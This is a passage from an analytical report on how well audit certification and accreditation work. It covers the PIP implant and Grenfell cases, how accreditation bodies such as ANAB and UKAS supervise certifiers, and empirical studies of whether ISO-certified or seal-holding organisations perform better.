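One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued in the German courts that TÜV would have noticed the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. This is a strong argument about auditing, because a maker that sells thousands of implants has to buy enough gel to fill them, and its supplier's invoices are harder to fake than its own production records. But in case C-219/15, decided in February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records. If there was evidence that a device might not meet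 the requirements, however, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left it to national law to decide when a notified body that failed to do so had to pay compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Schmitt's claim.

French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent. Further appeals followed. The French findings don't contradict the EU ruling, because a body with no general duty to search for fraud can still be negligent in how it responds to warning signs. TÜV maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it too, and the criminal court in Marseille had treated TÜV as one of the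 victims.

The case led to changes in how notified bodies audit. In September 2013, while governments were reassessing these bodies, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. It also recommended that they compare the quantity of approved raw material a company bought or made with the number of finished products, which is very close to the check Schmitt had described. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced audits compulsory, but only at least once every five years.

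A surprise visit might not have caught PIP, whose staff had years of practice in hiding the silicone. The case is also unusual because TÜV was acting under medical device law, and most companies with ISO certificates aren't running a criminal fraud. Even so, most certifiers use the method that failed, a scheduled visit to look at records the client has prepared.

### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. RINA relied on an audit by a partner firm in Pakistan. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which Short and colleagues call clear violations of the standard, trapped some of the workers.

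A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson for the fire. The verdict changes who was to blame for the fire but not what the auditors should have found, since fire exits have to work however a fire starts.

The certifier has a better defence, which is that an audit shows only the conditions on the days it takes place. A manager can unlock the doors for the auditor and lock them again afterwards, and this could well be what happened. It is a much less convincing explanation for the barred windows, because bars are fixed to the building and anyone who walks round it can see them. The auditors either didn't look at the windows or didn't think the bars mattered.

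PIP deceived its auditors by hiding drums and falsifying papers, and catching it would have taken a suspicious auditor and a check of the accounts. At Ali Enterprises, at least part of the danger was in plain view. We can't tell from these cases how often certified companies have such problems, because both became famous through their victims, while audits that get a hazard fixed, such as by making a factory owner remove window bars, go unreported.

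### Whether auditors should catch fraud

Certifiers often respond to such cases by saying that an audit isn't a fraud investigation, which is largely true. Oxbow's auditor has a few days, depends on the firm's cooperation, and can't search desks or force anyone to answer. If several employees agree to lie and prepare documents to support the lie, a competent auditor may well believe them. Treating every client as a suspect would also make audits slower and more expensive for the honest majority, who might stop telling the auditor about their problems.

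But the argument proves less than certifiers sometimes want it to. Financial auditors aren't detectives either, but their standards require them to plan for the risk that fraud has materially distorted the accounts. In management system certification, the IAF's document on the subject, *Dealing with Fraudulent Behaviour*, is informative rather than mandatory (IAF, 2023). Many of the failures in this market also don't involve a clever client, and an auditor doesn't need powers of investigation to visit the site, choose the records personally or notice bars on a window.

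The EU court's distinction also makes sense for ordinary certificates, although the ruling doesn't apply to them. An auditor needn't begin with suspicion but has to respond to warning signs. If Oxbow's twelve monthly access reviews all have the same creation date, the auditor should ask why, and shouldn't accept a more convincing set the next morning.

A bank that receives an accredited certificate can therefore reasonably expect that a competent auditor spent about the prescribed time on the client, chose the samples, talked to the people who do the work and followed up anything that didn't fit. Such an audit should find a control that fails half the time, but it may miss some false records and may not have tested the one control that the bank's own money depends on. For that control, the bank can ask Oxbow how many records the auditor checked and who picked them.

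## How accreditation bodies supervise certifiers and where they have failed

The bank can't tell whether Oxbow's auditor picked the records or accepted whatever a manager brought. The accreditation body is responsible for finding out, but it also works from samples, usually announces its visits, and collects its fees from the certifiers it supervises.

### The application and the office visit

ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) describes the application process at the main American accreditation body. A new certifier first submits evidence that it meets the basic requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and pays a nonrefundable fee. It then applies separately for each standard it wants to certify against. ANAB checks that it has assessors who know the field, announces the application on its website, and accepts public comments for 30 days. An assessor may make a preliminary visit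 to explain the requirements but can't tell the applicant how to meet them, just as a certifier can't tell its clients.

So far ANAB has seen mainly documents, all of which the applicant can prepare, so it also visits the applicant's office and watches audits before it decides whether to accredit the applicant. The applicant has to arrange suitable audits for ANAB to watch, so the applicant has some influence over what ANAB sees first.

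After accrediting a certifier, ANAB assesses its office at least once a year, in a cycle that lasts up to five years. According to Eastern Research Group's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2021), a report for the US Department of Labor, assessors interview managers and auditors and read records. They check how the certifier trains its auditors, sets the number of audit days, reviews reports, withdraws certificates and handles complaints. ANAB can do all this by video, and its manual counts a remote assessment as "on-site". ANAB tells the certifier in advance who will assess it, and the same team leader normally stays for the whole cycle.

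A certifier that knows the date of an assessment can complete missing records and rehearse its managers. If the assessor chooses which client files to read on the day, the certifier would have to tidy all of them, which is harder. But the assessor can read only a few. Suppose Oxbow's certifier has 300 clients and the assessor reads 12 files. The chance that the assessor reads the file of any particular lenient audit is 4%. If one lenient audit in four can be detected from its paperwork, the chance of detection is 1%. In the invented figures used for Oxbow, leniency is profitable at that level unless the certifier stands to lose more than $260,000 if caught. An assessor can improve the chance of detection by looking for odd files, such as a run of long audits that found nothing wrong.

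### Watching the auditors

ANAB also watches at least one full audit a year. It sends as many assessors as the certifier sends auditors, so that each auditor can be observed even if they split up. ANAB's team leader selects the audit. European Accreditation (2014) advised its members to consider the client's size and complexity, recent changes, earlier nonconformities, anything worrying in its file, and whether the audit was its first when choosing which one to watch.

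Clients can't easily avoid this. If Oxbow refused to let ANAB watch, its certifier would have to remove ANAB's symbol from the certificate or withdraw the certificate. Switching certifiers wouldn't help, because ANAB would forbid the new one to issue Oxbow an ANAB-accredited certificate.

A witness audit is a good test of an auditor's competence but a weaker test of how thoroughly they usually work. An auditor who doesn't know how to check access to a payroll database can't learn it just for the assessor's visit, but one who normally leaves at three o'clock will stay until five when an assessor is watching. The certifier can also send its best auditors unless the accreditation body asks for particular ones.

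### Suspension and withdrawal

When assessors find a nonconformity, the certifier has to correct it and address its cause. If the problem is serious, the accreditation body can suspend the certifier. If ANAB suspends a certifier for a particular standard, the certifier can't issue new ANAB-accredited certificates to that standard until the suspension ends. If ANAB withdraws the whole accreditation, the certificates issued under it lose their accredited status.

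In Britain, UKAS expects most suspended bodies to regain accreditation within three months, or nine in exceptional cases. It generally withdraws accreditation when a suspended body hasn't fixed its problems, but will also do so if senior managers lack integrity.

A case in Dubai shows why an accreditation body might hesitate to withdraw a certifier's accreditation. Two undercover journalists posed as directors of a nonexistent electrical firm and bought an ISO 9001 certificate for it from an accredited certifier. The Dubai Accreditation Centre investigated and withdrew the certifier's accreditation. According to Gulf News' *DAC withdraws accreditation, leaving fate of nearly 1,500 certificates hanging in balance*, this left nearly 1,500 certificates in doubt, though some of those clients had presumably passed a real audit. After such a withdrawal, the certificates stay searchable in IAF CertSearch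 for three months. The centre acted firmly once it knew of the problem, but it found out from journalists posing as clients, which its own assessors apparently hadn't done.

### Who evaluates the accreditation body

UKAS's *International Accreditation Forum (IAF)* explains that accreditation bodies examine one another. Normally every four years, a team from other accreditation bodies reads the records of the body under evaluation and observes its assessors at work. The team sees a client like Oxbow only while watching an assessor watch an auditor, and both the assessor and the auditor know they are being observed.

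Peer evaluators understand the work better than outside inspectors would. But they also have reasons to be lenient, because their own employers will be evaluated in turn and a harsh finding reflects badly on a system they all belong to. The IAF was funded by membership fees. According to its quality manual, IAF (2023), its members included associations of certifiers as well as accreditation bodies. An IAF report to another organisation shows that its treasurer that year came from IQNET, a network of certifiers.

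The arrangement can suspend an accreditation body, but public examples are rare. On 3 January 2023 the laboratory association suspended AERSSC, a Nepalese accreditation body, from its own arrangement. ILAC's *Signatory status of AERSSC, Nepal suspended* attributes this to an earlier suspension by the Asia-Pacific regional group, but doesn't explain what AERSSC had done wrong. The case concerned laboratories, and no similar notice seems to exist for an accreditation body that supervised management system certifiers badly. Peer evaluators may have found serious faults and had them corrected in private, but outsiders can't check.

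Global ACI now runs a single arrangement for laboratories and certifiers. One of its committees manages the arrangement and another oversees ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, according to UKAS. Global ACI's *Newsletter* gives 1 May 2027 as the target date for a common recognition mark. The mark should help buyers see that a certificate belongs to the system, but it won't show how strictly the accreditation body supervised the issuer.

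### One accreditation body or several

Regulation (EC) 765/2008, which gives each EU state a single national accreditation body, is meant to keep commercial pressure out of accreditation. The national body may not operate for profit, compete with other national bodies or sell the services that certifiers sell. A certifier normally has to apply in the country where it is established, with exceptions such as when the national body doesn't offer accreditation for the relevant activity. European Accreditation adds that the national body may not have a conflict of interest with an applicant.

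The United States leaves accreditation to the market. Eastern Research Group names two American accreditation bodies, ANAB and IAS, that had joined the IAF's arrangement for management systems. Neither is a government agency. In 2020 ANAB accredited 26 certifiers for ISO 45001, the health and safety standard, and 16 of them were in the United States. IAS accredited 48, but only six were in the United States. Certifiers usually seek accreditation in their own country, but outside the EU's rules they can generally apply to a foreign body, apply to several bodies, or go without accreditation.

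This freedom would let a certifier shop for a lenient supervisor. Suppose one accreditation body watches eight of its audits a year and another watches two. Both have signed the recognition arrangement, so buyers treat certificates issued under either body as equivalent. Under the second body, the certifier pays for less of the assessors' time and runs a smaller risk of a bad finding. If it switches, the stricter body loses the assessment fees and any fee it charges per certificate. The stricter body is therefore tempted to be lenient to keep a client, as Oxbow's certifier is, and the client it could lose is much larger.

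Accreditation bodies have some defences against certifiers that shop for lenient accreditation. ANAB requires a certifier to complete its full application process even if another recognised body has already accredited it. Global ACI has mandatory rules on harmonising sanctions and on assessing certifiers that work in several countries, both listed in UKAS's *Certification Body accreditation*. These minimum requirements should stop the most blatant shopping if accreditation bodies apply them.

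Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how strict accreditation bodies are, so it isn't known how often certifiers choose one for its leniency. The 42 foreign certifiers on IAS's list may have chosen it for other reasons, such as because their customers recognise the American name or because their own country has no recognised body for the standard. A monopoly doesn't guarantee rigour, since the worst documented failure of supervision happened in a country with only one national accreditation body.

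### UKAS and Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The cladding panels had a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which UKAS accredited. UKAS also accredited BRE, whose laboratory ran large-scale fire tests on cladding systems containing two brands of insulation found on the tower. Product certification and product testing have their own standards, so the case doesn't show how well UKAS supervised ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001 certifiers. But UKAS used much the same methods, including yearly visits, checks of sample files and observation of the work.

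*The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), a volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, found that UKAS hadn't kept to its own timetable. Its policy was to review each of the BBA's product schemes at least every four years, but between 2008 and 2016 it assessed the scheme for walls and cladding once, in 2009. It also planned to watch BRE's large-scale fire tests every year from 2011 to 2016, but watched only one, in 2016.

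UKAS also looked at the wrong things when it assessed the BBA's work. It checked whether staff had followed the steps in the contract with the manufacturer, but the contract for the Grenfell panels described one of those steps only as "behaviour under fire". An assessor reading that couldn't know what the BBA's project manager was supposed to check, let alone whether the manager had checked it properly.

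Much of the system relied on the supervised bodies to report their own failures. In 2014 the BBA learned of a very serious misstatement about fire performance in its certificate for Kingspan K15 insulation. It didn't tell UKAS or record the error where an assessor would find it. BRE's internal audits, which were meant to cover what UKAS couldn't sample, were inadequate from 2012 to 2016. UKAS criticised them repeatedly and in 2012 threatened not to renew BRE's accreditation. BRE satisfied UKAS at the next visit, but the problems had returned by 2014.

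UKAS visited the BBA twice in the two months after the fire, and this time it examined the certificate for the Grenfell panels in detail. In July it required two changes, both of which the BBA had already arranged. The assessors didn't notice that the original fire classifications covered only panels fixed with rivets, while the panels at Grenfell were cassettes, folded at the edges and hung on hidden rails. The lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012, and UKAS's 2009 assessment had examined this person's own work on a cladding product. UKAS knew about the possible conflict, but its policy required a gap of only two years.

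The inquiry's account of 2021 is in some ways more worrying, because by then UKAS had had four years to change. In October 2020 Kingspan withdrew several of BRE's test reports because the material tested hadn't been representative of the product on sale. UKAS found out five months later from the trade press. Its assessor visited BRE and advised in a report that further failures of the same kind might justify a suspension. BRE objected, so UKAS withdrew the report and issued a milder one without consulting the assessor. It then withdrew that one too and left the criticisms to the imminent routine assessment. The same assessor carried it out that summer and made numerous adverse findings. That assessment exposed the current faults, but the record of how long they had lasted largely dropped out of view. The Independent reported that UKAS's accreditation director told a hearing it "appears to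 be the case" that BRE hadn't learned from the past.

Better supervision might not have prevented the fire. The inquiry found that the manufacturers had deceived the BBA, and an assessor watching BRE burn a test wall would probably not have known that Kingspan had supplied unrepresentative insulation. An assessor might have noticed the problem with the panels, because the limits of the fire evidence were visible in the BBA's file. The inquiry concluded that UKAS "left a great deal to trust" and should have been more sceptical.

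It also criticised the system around UKAS. UKAS's only enforcement powers were to suspend or withdraw accreditation, and a certifier that disliked its supervision could usually operate without accreditation. Although UKAS had no British rival, most of its income came from fees paid by bodies that could give up their accreditation.

UKAS accepted before the inquiry that its systems needed improvement and said it had changed its policies. When the findings came out, it said it had already put important lessons into practice and would continue to do so. One change that is easy to verify concerns confidentiality. UKAS used to believe it had to keep the reasons for a sanction confidential, but its standard terms now make clear that this doesn't apply to fraud or to risks to people's health or safety.

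### Joint assessments after PIP

After the PIP breast implant fraud, European governments began sending joint teams to inspect notified bodies for medical devices in early 2013. Each team included the national authority responsible for the notified body, experts from other countries' authorities, and inspectors from the European Commission. The teams examined the notified body's own work, whereas peer evaluators mainly judge the supervisor's methods.

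By May 2014, assessors had examined at least one notified body in 22 of the 23 countries that had any. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) reports that every assessment found between 5 and 20 nonconformities. In about half the countries, one to six of these were major. The most common problems were poor evidence of staff qualifications, superficial review of manufacturers' clinical evidence and weak sampling of technical files. Of 22 bodies assessed in the first year, only five had ever carried out an unannounced audit. Another 14 had reserved the right to do so but never used it.

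In serious cases the authorities temporarily suspended the notified body or narrowed its field of work, and one body lost its designation completely. The Commission didn't publish a total for the suspensions and restrictions, and figures from the time differ. Ramaley (2013), in *The Beginning of the End for Fake ISO 13485 Certificates*, cites a Commission report that two of 11 notified bodies had to stop issuing certificates. Maxwell (2013), in *Notified bodies dropping like flies*, counted at least five sanctioned bodies when 12 had undergone joint audits, though the five may not all have been among the 12. Several other bodies withdrew during 2013 before anyone had announced a joint visit.

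European Commission (2012) put the number of notified bodies at around 80, while MDCPP's *Overview of NBs at Each Stage of the Process* (2020) shows 49 still designated under the old rules, not counting Turkey. Stricter supervision probably explains part of the fall, but some bodies may have merged or decided that the new EU law would cost them too much.

National authorities had rechecked their own notified bodies in 2012, which led to corrections or restrictions in at least eight countries. The joint teams still found major problems afterwards, as well as weaknesses in some of the authorities. This suggests that outsiders notice things the usual supervisor has missed or got used to. It isn't proof, because nobody sent a purely national team to the same bodies at the same time for comparison. The European Commission, which took part in the joint visits, later judged on its web page about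 the programme that they had been useful. Governments agreed to make them compulsory for every new or renewed designation, and one of the first five compulsory visits ended with a refusal.

### What the published sanctions show

UKAS publishes a count of its sanctions every quarter. The figures in its *Sanctions* from January 2020 to September 2026 add up to nine imposed suspensions of certification bodies and nine imposed withdrawals. Five of the nine suspensions came in the first nine months of 2026, which could reflect stricter supervision or, with numbers this small, chance. The counts cover certifiers of products and people as well as management systems, and leave out sanctions that affected only part of a body's accreditation.

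ANAB gives a reason for each withdrawal and suspension it lists. It has recorded 78 withdrawals since January 2020, many of them for a single standard, and describes 72 as voluntary. Ten of those 72 followed an acquisition. Of the other six withdrawals, ANAB cites nonconformity for only one, alongside financial reasons. A separate list has eight suspensions since 2022, and ANAB doesn't cite poor auditing for any of them. It describes six as voluntary, one as financial and one as connected with the war in Ukraine.

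This does not show that poor auditing is very rare among American certifiers. "Voluntary" covers a certifier that no longer wants to offer a standard, but it could also cover one that resigned because it expected a bad result. ANAB may also have found poor audits and had the certifier correct them without suspending it.

These lists can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Neither gives the number of certifiers supervised each year, though an outsider could reconstruct that from old directories. A harder problem is that the lists include only failures that a supervisor found and chose to punish. UKAS could have reported no sanctions against the BBA in 2015 because it had rarely checked. To estimate a rate, someone would have to pick certificates at random and repeat the audits behind them without warning the certifiers.

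### The argument over enforcement

Christopher Paris, who runs the quality consultancy Oxebridge, has long argued that accreditation bodies protect certifiers instead of policing them. In a LinkedIn post, Oxebridge cited a complaint it made in 2023 about the certifier Control Union. It says Control Union ignored the complaint for more than a year and a half, so Oxebridge asked the Dutch accreditation body, RvA, to investigate a breach of the rules on complaints. Oxebridge says RvA passed the matter back to Control Union.

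The allegation comes from one side of a dispute and is unproven. Sending a new complaint to the certifier first is sensible, because the certifier has the records and may settle it quickly. But if the complaint is that the certifier doesn't answer complaints, sending it back to the certifier leaves it unexamined.

The IAF told critics, in a statement that TrainingZone published in 2002, that all complaints lodged with it were "fully investigated" and that it required its members to correct faults. Many practitioners don't believe it. In *The IAF is concerned with Ethics and Accountability of Accreditation Bodies*, a discussion on a forum for quality professionals, Vianna complained that the market had moved from low-cost certification to "low-cost accreditation". Another contributor thought the existing rules were good enough but that nobody enforced them. People who post on such forums are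 probably more frustrated than most, but the Grenfell findings fit the second complaint, since UKAS broke its own rules on how often to check certifiers.

There is also evidence that supervision by accreditation bodies can work. Ramaley, who helped write the IAF's rules for certifying medical device makers, says that auditors qualified only for ISO 9001 used to lead these audits, and that certifiers changed their teams when stricter competence rules took effect in July 2012 because they could otherwise lose their accreditation. Ramaley isn't a neutral witness, but the account is believable. An assessor can check an auditor's qualifications from a file, so supervision should work better for qualifications than for how thorough the audit was.

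IAF's launch announcement for Global ACI, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026), presents the merger as a way to strengthen worldwide trust, but the merger is too recent to show results.

The IAF's chair gave a more substantial reply, which conceded part of the critics' case. In *Ethical and Professional Responsibility in Accreditation*, Riva (2025) wrote that the system had become convoluted and that it diluted responsibility. When an audit goes wrong, the team leader, the decision-maker, top management and the impartiality committee can blame each other. Riva proposed that accreditation bodies punish certifiers directly for their auditors' misconduct, that everyone involved follow one code of ethics, and that each certifier name an accountable manager who is responsible for the whole process, including legally.

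Holding the certifier responsible for its auditors would discourage leniency, but only if someone detects it. The accountable manager in Riva's proposal is a riskier idea, because this person would also decide how long an audit needs to be, in place of fixed tables such as those in MD 5. A good manager might give a difficult client more time. But audit days are one of the few things about an audit that an assessor can check against an outside standard, and under the proposal the assessor could compare them only with the manager's judgement.

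## Whether certified organisations perform better

Sanction lists include only the failures that a supervisor noticed and punished, so they can't be used to work out how many certificates are undeserved. Researchers have also compared certified organisations with uncertified ones. If certified suppliers suffer fewer data breaches, the bank has a good reason to ask Oxbow for a certificate even though some audits are poor.

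Such a gap can arise in two ways. Certification may improve a firm, which researchers call a treatment effect. For example, Oxbow might start checking leavers' accounts because it knows an auditor will ask about them. The other possibility is that already well-run firms are more likely to get certified, since they can pass the audit with little extra work. This is called selection, and it would produce a gap even if certification changed nothing.

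The bank may not care which explanation is right, as long as certified suppliers are safer on average. But it should care if it plans to require every supplier to be certified, because good suppliers would then no longer stand out by choosing certification, and the bank would gain only from whatever improvement certification causes. Oxbow's directors should also care, because certification that only confirms what they were already doing wastes money unless it wins customers.

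The clearest test would be to certify a randomly chosen half of a group of firms. Nobody seems to have done this with ISO certificates, so the research compares firms that chose to be certified with firms that did not.

### ISO 9001 and Californian companies

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) analysed nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with a control group that didn't and comparing how the two groups fared afterwards. Matching reduces selection bias, but only for differences recorded in the data. If adopters tend to be large manufacturers, researchers can compare them with other large manufacturers, but they can't account for an unrecorded difference such as an ambitious new manager.

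The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among surviving companies, sales, employment, total payroll and average annual earnings all grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates also fell slightly, but *Quality Management and Job Quality* reports no fall in the total cost of injuries. The injuries avoided may have been minor, or a few serious accidents may have accounted for most of the cost.

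Selection could explain part of the survival result. A company that expects to run out of money soon is unlikely to start preparing for a certificate, and its sales figures may not yet show the trouble. The growth results may understate the certified companies' advantage, because more of the uncertified companies failed and those left for the comparison were probably the stronger ones.

Even if certification does increase sales, that doesn't mean the product got better. If Oxbow wins the bank's contract because it has a certificate, its sales will rise and it will probably hire people, whether or not it has changed how it writes payroll software. The study is good evidence that ISO 9001 is associated with business success and doesn't seem to harm workers, but it is much weaker evidence about what customers receive.

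### ISO 14001 and pollution

Environmental studies come closer to measuring what an outsider wants to know, because American regulators keep records on individual factories. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined 3,709 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 for which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance.

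The researchers first estimated how likely each facility was to get certified, given its earlier compliance, emissions, inspections, size and location. They then compared compliance, allowing for the chance that whatever led a facility to seek certification also affected its compliance. They concluded that certification cut the time facilities spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which they put at about 25 days a year. The standard error is 3.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 points.

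Before adjustment, the gap was far smaller, with certified facilities out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. (The paper's average for the whole sample is also 11.4%, so at least one of these figures must be slightly off.) The adjustment made the apparent benefit about seven times as large. This could be right if facilities with compliance problems were more likely to seek certification, and there is some sign of that. A facility that had been out of compliance for about half of 1995 and 1996 had a 1.8% chance of getting certified, compared with about 1% for facilities that had complied all the time or not at all. Still, most of the estimated effect comes from the statistical model and depends on its assumptions.

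One assumption is that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to seek certification. The researchers defend this by pointing out that clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, and seldom directly limit how much a plant may emit. A plant with high emissions might still have more equipment to maintain, and so more rules it could break. But the result held when the researchers let emissions affect compliance directly.

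Regulators also decide which plants are out of compliance, and the nine regulators the researchers consulted thought well of ISO 14001. One said very few regulators would give a certified plant an automatic pass. But even slight leniency would improve certified plants' compliance records without reducing their air pollution.

*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) reports that, in a sample of over 3,000 facilities, those certified to ISO 14001 cut their pollution emissions more than uncertified ones. They did so even though ISO 14001 has limited power to monitor and punish its members, which is the "weak sword" of the title.

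Other researchers have found no such benefit. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu list several studies from 2003 to 2015 that found no significant effect or no relationship. They suggest that some heavy polluters get certified to reduce public pressure and inspections, in which case certification might barely reduce their emissions or even accompany higher ones. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance* (2019), the published version of their own study of transport equipment makers, concluded that encouraging certification might work for large firms. The favourable findings also deserve somewhat less weight, because much of the research on ISO 14001 uses similar methods in a few countries and tends to reach optimistic results.

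Differences in how seriously facilities apply the standard may explain some of this disagreement. When researchers graded the quality of implementation, they found that certified facilities as a whole did no better environmentally than uncertified ones, and only the certified facilities that had implemented the standard well did better. This is what one would expect if some certified systems are decoupled from daily work. The selection problem remains, since good managers may both implement the standard properly and keep pollution down for other reasons. An average for all certified facilities can hide differences between them, and a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell how well the facility implemented the standard.

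### ISO/IEC 27001 and share prices

The bank would most like to know whether suppliers with ISO/IEC 27001 certificates have fewer breaches, but researchers have mostly studied other questions. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen) reports that the literature deals mainly with why firms adopt the standard, and that a few studies of share prices and profits have found mixed results.

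The usual method is an event study, which compares a company's share price around the day of an announcement with the price expected from the market's movements. Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security investments*, studied 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications worldwide and found that shares fell relative to expectations when companies received their certificates. They cite an earlier study by Deane and colleagues of 111 American announcements, after which shares gained 0.72% over two days. Özmen and colleagues mention two smaller studies, of 32 and 25 companies, that found no clear effect. They also cite research on 143 US-listed firms that linked certification to higher profitability and labour productivity.

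A fall in the share price needn't mean that certification is bad for security. Getting certified can take 6 to 18 months and cost over 50,000 euros, and investors may expect more spending to follow. They may also suspect an undisclosed breach, because firms are more likely to invest in security in the year after one. Malliouris and Simpson found the opposite reaction to Cyber Essentials, a simpler British scheme, with shares rising after 145 certifications. Many UK government departments require their suppliers to hold that certificate, so investors may have been expecting new contracts.

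Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, so they are a poor measure of how well it protects payroll data, especially if a leak would mostly harm its customers' employees.

### Breaches and insurance claims

There is very little direct evidence on breaches. In a student thesis, Pandey compared certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major data breaches, and identified access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas of the standard that matter most for prevention. This may help a firm decide where to look first. But a sample made up only of breaches can't show whether certification prevents them, because it leaves out organisations, certified or not, that were not breached.

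Insurance records are more promising, and the best-known figure comes from Cyber Essentials. That scheme covers five technical areas, including firewalls and malware protection, and is much narrower than ISO/IEC 27001. A minister said in the UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that organisations with the certificate were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it.

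Selection probably explains part of that 92%. The Record reported that just over 31,000 organisations held the certificate, out of more than 5 million eligible, so fewer than 1% had chosen to get one. A small firm that volunteers for a security scheme probably also installs its updates and backs up its files. We can't tell how much of the difference the scheme caused without knowing whether the insurers compared firms of similar size and industry.

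Selection can also make certification look less effective than it is. If firms get certified after a breach, a simple comparison may show that certified firms have had more breaches. Researchers who accounted for this found that Israeli firms that adopted more security controls were less likely to suffer a breach. Rehearsing the response to an attack also seems to help. Firms that did so were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, according to a study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan described in Recamara's *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*.

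These findings make it plausible that ISO/IEC 27001 reduces breaches at firms that actually run the controls, but they give no reason to expect a benefit at a firm that invented its record of the rehearsal. An insurer could settle much of the question by comparing firms' claims before and after certification with the claims of similar firms that never sought it.

### Privacy seals that attracted the wrong websites

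Certified firms can be worse, as a group, than uncertified ones. In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices for a yearly fee of up to $7,999. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that had the seal in January 2006 with the rest of about half a million popular websites.

Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested them with automated systems. The systems entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages it received. They also used isolated virtual computers to install the software that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman ran the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau.

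| Sites | Number tested | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to fail the tests as sites without one, although nearly 95% of the sites with a seal passed. The difference remained after Edelman adjusted for each site's popularity and type. It also remained when the comparison included only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

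The explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when people know more about themselves than the other side does, and those with the most to hide are the most eager to take part. Without a seal, strangers have no reason to trust a site that plans to flood them with email, so it gains more from one than a careful, well-known site does. This wouldn't matter much if the seal were hard for bad sites to get, but TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. Edelman found that it had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without concluding that any required a member to change its practices.

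TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out had left its programme and that TRUSTe had listed a third by mistake. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe is right that the tests didn't measure compliance with its rules, which set no limit on how much email a site could send. But visitors probably didn't know that, and the seal was valuable to websites because people took it as a general sign of honesty.

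BBBOnLine investigated applicants more than TRUSTe did, requiring them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. With only three failures among 287 sites, its better result could be due to chance, so the table mainly shows that it avoided TRUSTe's problem. BBBOnLine was also slow, had issued only 631 seals, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

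TRUSTe's members seem to have become worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were bad by Edelman's measure, compared with 1.8% two years later and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them, and some dishonest early members may have disappeared before then. If the trend is real, later members could exploit the reputation that the honest first members had built. That would explain how a poor seal survived, since many visitors still judged it by the well-known companies that displayed it.

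The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged in a complaint that TRUSTe had skipped promised yearly reviews more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and admitted no wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

Accredited ISO certifiers must do much more than TRUSTe did, so the 5.4% figure can't be applied to ISO certificates. The closest parallel to TRUSTe's certification is the paperwork certificate, which a bad firm can also get with little effort.

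### How unearned certificates devalue the rest

A certificate should raise the bank's confidence only if sound suppliers are more likely to hold one than weak suppliers are. Edelman derives this condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For a supplier that is either sound or weak, the rule is

P(sound | certified) = P(certified | sound) × P(sound) / [P(certified | sound) × P(sound) + P(certified | weak) × P(weak)]

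Suppose the bank can choose among 3,000 suppliers, of which 1,800 have sound security and 1,200 are weak. Before it sees any certificates, it should be 60% confident that a supplier picked at random is sound. Proper audits have produced 900 certificates, 90 of which belong to weak suppliers because auditors miss things. If there were no other certificates, the bank could be 90% confident that a certified supplier is sound.

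Now suppose some of the remaining suppliers get certificates without a real audit. Weak suppliers have more reason to want these unearned certificates, so suppose only one in five goes to a sound supplier. Unearned certificates make up 10% of all certificates if there are 100 of them, and 40% if there are 600.

| Unearned share | Sound suppliers with a certificate | Weak suppliers with a certificate | Bank's confidence in a certified supplier |
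|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 830 of 1,800 (46.1%) | 170 of 1,200 (14.2%) | 83% |
| 40% | 930 of 1,800 (51.7%) | 570 of 1,200 (47.5%) | 62% |

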